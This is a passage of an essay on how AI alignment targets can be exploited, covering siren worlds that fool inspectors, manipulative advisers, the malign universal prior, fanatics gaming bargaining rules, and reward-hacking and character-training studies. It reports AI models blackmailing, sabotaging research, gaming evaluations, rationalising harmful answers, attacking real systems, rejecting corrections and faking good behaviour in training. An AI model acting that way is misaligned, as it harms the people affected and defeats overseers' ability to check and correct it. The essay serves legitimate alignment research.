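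The evil system is there only to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, a search through all possible worlds for the one people would rate highest could find a siren world without anybody intending it. Armstrong got the idea from Christiano's hypothetical person, who deliberates and then defines what is valuable.

Armstrong describes a "marketing world", which hides nothing on purpose but scores as high as possible on whatever the inspectors check. Such worlds are a problem even if good worlds outnumber siren worlds, as one might hope, since a siren world needs both suffering and an elaborate way to conceal it. He compares a world of free and happy people with a world of lifelike puppets under someone's complete control. The puppets would look happier, because happy people don't spend every moment proving it to an observer. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem, since the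 search then favours worlds that pass those checks as well.

This argument is informal, and it holds only if looking perfect requires giving up some of what makes a world good. Otherwise, the highest-scoring world could still be excellent, as in the benign cases of Goodhart's law.

Image-recognition systems often fail on unusual or specially altered pictures, and Wei Dai suspects that human values likewise make sense only in a limited range of situations. A system that sincerely tries to find what people like best might then find options they can't resist, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

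In one of his examples, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is acceptable to shut the game down, and whether it matters if the game is saved first or identical copies are running elsewhere. Human instincts are a poor guide because they developed without any such creatures. Always leaving the game running isn't safe either, because it could waste resources that would do more good if used differently.

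More reflection may not help. In reply to Dai, Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong writer, argued that the danger comes from reflection and that instinct protects us from it. If someone's grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people, he argued, they should trust the feeling that this is wrong. Dai came to see reasoning and instinct as checks on each other. These checks work against ordinary mistakes, but a strong search could select an argument that satisfies both.

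### Limiting the search and the inputs

Armstrong's own remedy is to search less. A system could choose at random among the worlds that people would call acceptable, or it could stop at the first acceptable one. Suppose one world in 10<sup>100</sup> is acceptable and one in 10<sup>120</sup> is a siren or marketing world. A search through 10<sup>110</sup> random worlds would find about ten billion acceptable ones, with roughly a one in ten billion chance of finding a deceptive one. A search through every possible world would certainly include the deceptive ones and rank them above the others.

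A more practical version considers only the worlds that would follow from a small number of real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million worlds, which is probably too few to include a deceptive one by chance. But this safeguard fails if one of the decisions gives control to a system that itself searches for whatever people will approve of.

These figures are invented, and the remedy works only if acceptable worlds are far more common than deceptive ones. It also gives up the best worlds along with the most deceptive ones, so designers who chose a reflective target in the hope of an excellent future would have to settle for a good one.

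Dai suggests protecting the people who reflect. They could live with other people in a familiar, supportive simulated environment where no outsider could manipulate them. They would meet strange ideas only when they were ready. A system could learn from actual people at first and later work out what these protected people would conclude, so that it wouldn't have to keep relying on actual people if something corrupted their values.

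One objection is that people may misjudge things they have never experienced. The journalist Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate prisoners until he volunteered to undergo it. Christiano and Dai reply that the protected people could choose such an experience once they knew how to have it safely. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what counts as safe and when people are ready. A filter that keeps out manipulative arguments also influences which moral conclusions people reach, so if the system operates the filter, it regains much of the power that the protected environment took away.

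### Advisers who take over the verdict

Christiano's definition gives the hypothetical person enormous computing power. She would need it because nobody can judge whole futures unaided, and she might use it to create advisers far cleverer than herself. An adviser with aims of its own could persuade her to give the verdict it wanted, or mislead her about what her verdict would do. Under the definition, the adviser's aims would then count as her values. The real-world AI system would be pursuing its formal target, T, exactly as its designers defined it, so it would not have to exploit anything.

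She would therefore face the real designers' problem of building an advanced AI system safely. She has more time than they do and no competitors, but more time also means more chances to make a fatal mistake. If the risk were one in 10,000 for each year of deliberation, it would add up to about 10 per cent over a thousand years and to near certainty over a hundred thousand. She could keep the total risk small only if the yearly risk fell over time.

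The setting could distort her verdict in other ways. Slepnev points out that she might conclude she is in a simulation and change her behaviour. Dai suggests that if her values are partly selfish, she might favour herself over the real person whose values she is supposed to represent.

Designers could give her less computing power, but she would then be less able to examine complicated plans. They could also have many copies of her deliberate separately and compare their verdicts. That would catch a mistake only some copies made, but not a temptation they all gave in to. These arguments are informal.

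### The simplest program that imitates a person

Christiano's suggested model of the hypothetical person, the simplest program that fits a record of someone's responses, relies on the same preference for simplicity as the Solomonoff or universal prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. The prior gives each program a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is its length in bits, and predicts new data from the programs that fit the data so far:

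probability of the next data = weight of the fitting programs that also produce the next data / weight of all the fitting programs

Christiano has argued that agents simulated inside some of these programs could influence the predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay that develops his argument and discusses objections to it, concerns the following possibility:

1. A very short program can simulate an entire universe, because simple laws can have complicated results.
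2. Some of these universes may contain intelligent beings, who work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. The beings write a sequence of data in a part of their universe that is easy to specify. A program that simulates their universe and reads out that part is now one of the hypotheses in the prior.
4. They copy the real data up to an important moment and then switch to whatever predictions serve their own aims.

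A program that simulates our universe must also specify where to find the data, such as one particular camera or brain, and that could take many bits. The beings can choose a place that takes fewer bits to specify. If their program were 20 bits shorter than the one that simulates our universe, it would have about a million times the weight. Their program fits all the past data, so none of that data could be evidence against it.

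The record of a person's responses covers ordinary life, but the verdict depends on what the person would conclude after a very long deliberation. A program containing such beings could match the record perfectly and then return whatever verdict the beings chose. This would be a true loophole, because the beings would have searched deliberately for a way to satisfy the definition.

The universal prior is precisely defined, but the claim about what it contains has not been proved. No computer can calculate the prior, so nobody can check which programs have the most weight, and the weights depend on the programming language. Some critics argue that manipulative programs make up only a small part of the prior. Real systems would also use rough approximations of it, which probably couldn't simulate a universe. The beings would have to predict those approximations with limited computing power.

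Christiano's argument leaves out how long programs take to run, so one fix is to penalize slow ones. This would count against programs that simulate a universe and wait for intelligent life. But an accurate simulation of a human brain is slow too, so a heavy penalty might favour a crude imitation of the person. Designers could instead build the model from direct measurements of a brain. They would then not need to search through all possible programs, but they would need accurate measurements.

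### People who want to harm others

Even if the procedure predicts every person's conclusions perfectly, the rule that combines them can fail. In Nick Bostrom's parliament, delegates bargain and vote on behalf of the people they represent. They must bargain as if a lottery will decide the vote, so that 1 per cent of the votes would give a 1 per cent chance of winning outright, although no lottery takes place. If they didn't bargain this way, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

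Thomas Cederborg objects to this rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) by considering a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the system can devise, and the other delegates must act as if those votes give it a real chance of happening. To avoid it, the other delegates will agree to vote for a lesser punishment if the fanatics' delegates do too. The lesser punishment can be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the system can devise something much worse.

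Arbital now contains a note by Yudkowsky that puts figures on this. Suppose that other people value a future run as they wish at 1, nothing at all at 0, and the future the fanatics want at −h. If fanatics are a share p of the population, the average value that everyone else expects without a deal is

(1 − p) − p × h

| Share of fanatics (p) | Harm they want (h) | Value others expect without a deal |
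|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | −9.01 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | −0.001 |

In the second row, everyone else would do slightly better by giving the fanatics the whole future and receiving nothing. In the third, they would accept a future as bad as −9. A tenth as many fanatics would have about the same power if they wanted something ten times as bad. This can happen even if nobody bluffs, because each delegate looks for the best deal and the rule gives a bargaining advantage to those who sincerely want to do harm.

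One reader thinks true fanatics are rare and doubts that anyone would still want eternal torture after reflection. If nobody did, the problem would disappear. Cederborg replies that in any population the rule gives most influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whether or not their motive is religious.

Another reader of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* objects that the threat depends on there being no limit to how bad people can consider an outcome. If there is a limit, the lesser punishment might be nearly as bad as the worst one, and the fanatics would have little to bargain with. Cederborg answers that the lesser punishment must be one people can comprehend, so a clever system could still devise something far worse.

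His milder example is more convincing because it needs no extreme outcomes. Steve wants everyone else punished but will settle for extra resources. The more hateful he is, the more he gets, so an assembly that includes him would reward hatred even if nobody were ever hurt.

The flaw went unnoticed for years, possibly because the parliament was designed for ethical theories, which don't suffer when they lose a vote. Bostrom proposed it in 2009 to weigh such theories against each other, Arbital suggested using it for people in 2016, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord set out the approach in detail in 2021.

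### Changing the bargaining rule

Cederborg proposes that the system count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else. The fanatics could no longer threaten anyone with punishment, so nobody would have to bargain with them.

This seems a clear improvement, but Cederborg describes such influence over preferences about oneself as necessary but far from sufficient. The system would still have to decide which preferences are about Steve and which show concern for him. A fanatic might sincerely believe that punishment would save Steve's soul. Someone else might want a world without music, which isn't a preference about Steve, but satisfying it would ruin his life if he were a musician. The gaps in the rule would therefore lie in these definitions, which is where a search for acceptable forms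 of the same harm would lead.

A stricter rule would let the system act only when nobody considers the result worse than having no such system. Then one fanatic who found any system intolerable unless it punished other people could block everything.

Designers could also add up people's preferences instead of using bargaining. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg examines a system that rescales everyone's scores to have the same variance and then maximizes the total. Cederborg finds that one person who gives the highest possible score to one option and the lowest to all the others would take complete control, even in a group with billions of ordinary people.

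To see how, suppose there are N options, all with equal weight in the variance. Rescaling puts Bob's favourite about √N points above every other option. If each of n other people likes half the options and dislikes the rest, their rescaled scores are +1 and −1, and together they can prefer one option to another by at most 2n points. Bob therefore gets his way whenever

√N > 2n

For eight billion people, this takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> options, which 68 yes-or-no decisions are enough to produce. Bob only has to care about a single outcome; he doesn't have to wish anyone harm. The same problem would arise if designers used this method to average the end points of one person's reflection, because an end point at which the person cared about only one outcome would outweigh the others.

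### Errors in predicting the verdict

This loophole is another instance of the optimizer's curse, with predicted verdicts as the estimates, so its mathematics is better developed than that of the other loopholes.

The longer the deliberation, the more likely the system is to make a mistake in predicting its end point. If the system predicts each of thirty answers correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all thirty right only 21 per cent of the time. Many plans won't depend on all thirty answers, but a search for the plan with the highest predicted verdict will tend to find one that depends on several doubtful answers all being favourable.

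The system could penalize uncertain predictions, provided it could estimate their uncertainty accurately. Designers could test this on shorter deliberations. They might ask a group of residents to spend a month studying the empty land, with access to experts and opposing arguments, then compare the residents' conclusions with the system's predictions. This would reveal errors that appear within a month, though not those that appear only after centuries. The system's predictions would also have to be accurate for the plans its search selects, so designers should test those plans as well as typical ones.

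### Checks on the whole procedure

Some proposed repairs don't depend on knowing which part has failed. One is to run several different extrapolation procedures and act only where they agree. If three procedures each approved 1 per cent of harmful plans, and their errors were independent, only one harmful plan in a million would pass all three. But a search through a billion harmful plans would still find about a thousand that passed. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since all the procedures start from the same people and could share the same weaknesses, as the ensembles of reward models did. Requiring agreement also excludes good plans. If ten procedures each independently accepted 90 per cent of good plans, only about 35 per cent of good plans would pass all ten.

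A final human veto, like Yudkowsky's Last Judge, could catch faults that the designers hadn't imagined. In the version Arbital describes, the programmers learn nothing from a veto except that it happened, and the judge, a volunteer, might even sit in a room with explosives that a veto would set off.

Under this severe arrangement, people can't keep trying until a result passes. If the judge misses a harmful result 5 per cent of the time, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of twenty harmful results will pass. A siren world could still fool the judge on the first attempt, and looking at a simulated future might itself be dangerous if it contained something that could manipulate the viewer. Cederborg adds that no such safeguard is certain to work, so none can make a bad target acceptable.

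Arbital also describes a check by extrapolated people:

1. The system works out what everyone would want on reflection.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want and lets them accept or reject the first result, without changing it.
3. If they reject it, the system repeats the extrapolation for everyone, leaving out any extrapolated wishes that would disregard other people if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote again.
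4. If they reject this too, the system shuts down.

The people in the extrapolation must not take the check into account, or they might adjust their wishes to pass it. This procedure could help against Cederborg's fanatics, because the contributors would probably reject a future full of punishment, and the fallback would exclude the fanatics' wishes. It gives much less protection against a faulty model of human reflection, because the contributors' votes come from the same model. An argument that misled everyone else could mislead the contributors too.

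The most ambitious repair is Yudkowsky's proposal to apply people's reflection to the procedure itself. Cederborg found the problem with the parliament by thinking about it, so better-informed people with more time would very likely find it too. But they would also need the power to act on what they found. In the version that Cederborg criticizes, the delegates vote on which successor system to build. The fanatics would have the same bargaining advantage in that vote as in any other, and could use it to keep the rule that gives them that advantage.

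## Does an agent that holds values itself still search for loopholes?

An agent that cares about something has little reason to look for plans that fool its own judgement, because such plans wouldn't get it what it cares about. This could remove one source of loopholes. But if training had made the agent's values differ from the intended values, V, it would still protect its own values and see nothing to correct.

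Most of the systems considered so far pick the action that scores highest by some standard, such as a learned value model or a prediction of what people would conclude on reflection. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022) that capable agents don't have to choose actions this way.

### Caring about work and caring about a verdict

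Turner imagines a mother who can choose what her son, who has been neglecting school, will care about. She could make him care about working hard or about whether she would judge that he is working hard. He might behave the same way for months in either case, but if he cares about her judgment, he gains by deceiving her whenever that is easier than studying. If she forbids copying, he will look for the next-easiest way to appear busy. Turner expects the nearest unblocked strategy problem in this kind of design, which is safe only if the mother would correctly judge every plan her son could think of. If he cares about the work itself, he gains nothing by deceiving her, because he would then not be working.

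Turner applies the same objection to targets based on reflection. A system that maximizes a hypothetical person's verdict still gains from plans that mislead that person, however wise they are.

He also offers his care for his brother as evidence. His idea of his brother's welfare must contain errors, and if Goodhart's curse turned every such error into a disaster, he would ruin his brother's life if he ever became clever enough. He is confident that he wouldn't, because he would not rate an enormous number of plans for his brother and carry out the highest-rated one. He knows that plan would probably have come out on top because of his own mistakes.

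This is good evidence that imperfect caring doesn't always end badly, but weaker evidence about agents that can search through far more plans than any person. Turner imagines Yudkowsky objecting that evolution built care for relatives into us over many generations. He answers that this care must still work through some mechanism, and that the mechanism evidently tolerates errors. His answer seems right, but nobody has shown that training would produce a similar mechanism in a machine.

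### Values that guide the search

For Turner, a value is a collection of influences on someone's decisions. A liking for sweets might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for sweets when they're in sight or planning how to get some when hungry. Someone who lost a few of these habits would still like sweets, so the collection doesn't have to be perfect. It also contains no score to maximize. A scientist who searched for whatever most strongly activated the brain circuits involved would probably find something bizarre, not a life with plenty of sweets.

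On this view, an agent's values guide its search for plans, including what it thinks about next. Suppose an agent wants to make diamonds. It could spend an hour improving its manufacturing method, or it could imagine in detail a hostile superintelligence that might talk it into a worthless plan. It predicts that imagining the superintelligence would lead to fewer diamonds, so it doesn't do it. An agent that only wanted a high score for its plans would have a reason to imagine the superintelligence.

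Turner sketches such an agent in code. The agent begins with an empty plan, and a generator proposes five changes at a time. The agent adopts the first change that raises the number of diamonds it expects. It repeats this until no proposed change raises that number, without ever ranking all possible plans.

This agent still keeps the changes that score higher, so it selects for overestimates. Its protection comes from the plans that its generator leaves out. Suppose that one plan in a million would fool the agent's judgement, and that its values steer it away from all but one in a thousand of those. After considering ten million plans, it has about a 1 per cent chance of having met one. After ten billion, it will have met about ten. A stronger search therefore needs better steering, and steering works only against errors that the agent can foresee.

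Turner anticipates this objection and attributes it to an imagined Nate Soares, who says that getting smarter looks a lot like considering more options. Turner replies that an agent that cares about diamonds won't want to become smarter in a way that deludes it. This gives the agent a motive to solve the problem that a verdict-seeking agent lacks, but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Turner grants that the agent would face its own alignment problem when it improved itself, but he expects the agent to solve it because it would have advantages that people lack.

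### Errors the agent has no reason to avoid

A reader's example shows how a search could strain an agent's values without any self-deception. An agent runs so many diamond factories that even tiny improvements in efficiency gain it a great deal, so it considers allowing some impurities. Its search for efficiency then forces it to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, a point on which its own concept is vague.

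Wherever the agent draws the line, it will be satisfied, but the people who trained it may not be. It has a reason to correct mistakes about what its own values imply, which resemble the gap between the current estimate, U, and the formal target, T, but it has no such reason to close the gap between T and V. If training had made the shopping service care about the family having plenty of sweets, the service would keep buying them without deceiving itself.

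Turner answers that this isn't the optimizer's curse. A child who likes mocha isn't searching for ways to differ from a parent who prefers latte. He agrees that an AI system that wanted paperclips would keep choosing plans that were bad for people, but attributes the danger to its taking power from them. His argument makes small errors in an agent's values less alarming, though it doesn't establish how small they must be.

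Turner also accepts that one of an agent's values can bias its reasoning about another. Someone who wants a golden laptop may dwell on how buying it would stimulate the economy, because that makes the purchase seem to serve their concern for other people. We usually call this motivated reasoning in people. Turner expects it to disappear once an agent is intelligent enough to settle such conflicts openly.

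### Would a mature agent become a maximizer?

One reader of Turner's essay accepts his account of how most people behave but doubts that it would hold for a very capable agent. Suppose the hard-working boy moves to a tropical island, where his lessons are on video and an indulgent grandmother keeps baking cakes. His old habits no longer fit, so he can cope immediately only if he recognizes "working hard" as his goal and works out what it requires there.

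The reader thinks powerful agents will need this ability and will use it to turn all their values into explicit goals, which they will eventually combine into a single function to maximize. A kind person might similarly combine "don't kill", "cheer people up" and "be a good friend" into a utilitarian theory, then do something extreme in its name. The agent would then be back to maximizing a score, with all the loopholes that brings.

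Another reader replies that few people do this. Even people who adopt a grand theory mostly go on deciding by their old habits, and they would be anxious about losing their other values. The boy's decision to adopt "working hard" as a goal would itself come from habits he already had. Human examples can't settle the disagreement. People have very little power to rewrite themselves, so their restraint may come from their values or just from a lack of opportunity.

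### Recognizing a bad action

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith grants that a system with slightly wrong values could create a worthless world if it optimized the long-term future extremely hard for those values. He would instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks systems with imperfect motivations could do this.

Carlsmith compares an image model recognizing a cat with one generating a cat. A model with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognize almost any ordinary photograph of one. The oddities would matter much more if it had to create the most catlike image possible. He thinks that refusing a bad action is closer to recognizing a cat. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

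Suppose a system cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The system may still refuse to tell the lies that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples and both be trustworthy. Even if it did look for the most "schmonest" action, Carlsmith sees no particular reason to expect that action to be a bid for power, whereas more power helps with almost any long-term goal.

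This is a sound reason to worry less about errors in a system's scruples than about errors in its goals. But the system's goals may lead it to search for actions that its scruples miss. People will want AI systems to do things like earn money over ten years without breaking the law, and every gap in a system's idea of lawbreaking could be profitable.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He considers the nearest unblocked strategy one of the two biggest problems for his approach, because a system that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying. With enough routes to power, even a system with ideal human scruples could do this. The other problem is giving the scruples enough weight that the system won't override them when the stakes are high, without making it too cautious to be useful.

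He is also very worried that a system might behave well in training just to get a chance to misbehave later. For these reasons, he relies partly on restricting what systems can do. He mainly hopes that systems of intermediate ability will be safe enough to help people find better methods for more capable ones.

### Checking new lessons against old values

An agent could also use its present values to decide what to learn. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn this idea into an algorithm. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent of the kind they study stores its experiences and trains on them, so a few faulty rewards can teach it a bad habit. Their agent first checks each new experience:

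1. It compares the reward it received with the one it expected. If they are close, it stores the experience.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It estimates how well each copy would do by the values it holds now.
4. It stores the experience if the copy that learned from it does at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the task.

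For the third step, the agent predicts what each copy would do over n steps and adds up

r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sup>n−1</sup>r<sub>n−1</sub> + γ<sup>n</sup>Q

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward that its learned reward model gives to step t, Q is its learned estimate of everything that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The reward model and the estimate stay fixed during the comparison, so the new experience can't change the standard that judges it.

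In one of the tests, an agent has to move a box upwards, but one cell at the bottom gives a spurious 5 points. An ordinary agent learns to keep returning to that cell, which moves the box down. The new agent predicts that learning from the 5 points would make it do the same. It judges that outcome worse by its current values, so it discards the experience.

Opryshko and colleagues tested agents in four small grid worlds and on three simulated robots. The ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards, while in all seven tasks the new agent finished about as well as one trained on the true reward.

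The new agent needs some initial experience without hacking, because otherwise it can't tell real progress from a faulty reward. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues removed the opportunity to hack during this first stage. For the robots, random movements were enough, since such movements were unlikely to trigger the fault. When the researchers skipped the first stage in the box task, the new agent did no better than an ordinary one.

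This clean start explains much of the success. In five of the seven tasks, an agent that kept its first reward model and checked nothing also did as well as the one trained on the true reward. The check mattered where that first model contained errors. In another grid world, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and the agent avoided the bucket only because the researchers supplied a model of what was really happening to the tomatoes. Designers could rarely provide such a model outside a simulation.

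The algorithm guarantees that if the agent's estimate of what a copy would truly achieve is never wrong by more than ε, storing an experience can't make the result more than 2ε worse than discarding it. The factor of two is needed because the agent could overrate one copy by ε and underrate the other by ε. But ε must cover the largest error in any situation, not just the average error. The guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time, so small losses can add up.

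Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't correct a mistake the agent already values. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to collect boosts over and over instead of following the course. If the reward model has learned to reward boosts, the check will accept experiences that make the agent better at collecting them. An agent that judges new lessons by its present values preserves those values whether they are right or wrong, and a more capable one might reject people's corrections for the same reason.

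### Training a model to have a character

Developers of language models now try to give their models values by describing a character for them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, is one of the lead authors.

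Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such training generalizes, using fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of refusing very similar temptations reduced this only to 15 per cent. When the examples also discussed the values behind the refusal, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

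A set of conversations with about one twenty-eighth as much text worked equally well, even though in these the model only advised users who faced ethical dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour.

Training against the known temptations had much the same weakness as a list of prohibitions. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems, which reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results suggest that training on reasons carries over to new situations better than training on examples, though Anthropic was testing its own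 models in invented scenarios.

The same good behaviour can also come from different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of values, then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models adopted different values. Developers can therefore influence which values a model infers from its training, but its behaviour in training may not reveal which ones it inferred.

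Character training doesn't favour good values by itself. *Open Character Training* (2025) used the same method to produce a loving persona and a deliberately misaligned one, though only the misaligned one lost a notable amount of ability. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) agrees that explaining values works better than rules or demonstrations, but warns that training one trait might strengthen another, such as a desire for power.

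A harder test is whether a trained character survives rewards for violating it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a constitution that included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of new requests of this kind, compared with 82 per cent for the original model after the same training. After 120 steps, the difference had almost vanished. Rewarding the models for following their constitution on other prompts slowed the change, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65 per cent.

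The models with a trained character also justified their harmful answers more often. Of these answers, 92 per cent followed written reasoning that the models' rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent for the original model. This is the motivated reasoning that Turner described, with the rewarded behaviour in place of the golden laptop. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards of this kind may have contributed to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems after arguing that they were simulated.

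Explaining the reasons for the rules made little difference in this experiment, whereas Li and colleagues had found that explanations made models less likely to reinterpret their rules to excuse breaking them. This may be because the reasons were odd, such as avoiding harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The model is also far smaller than the leading ones. Some effects of the character training did survive. After a similar experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks, the models with a trained character still cheated less than the original model on tasks of a different kind.

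Turner's agent would avoid experiences it expected to corrupt its values, and the agent built by Opryshko and colleagues can discard such experiences. The models in this experiment could do neither, because the researchers chose the prompts and the training reinforced whatever earned the reward.
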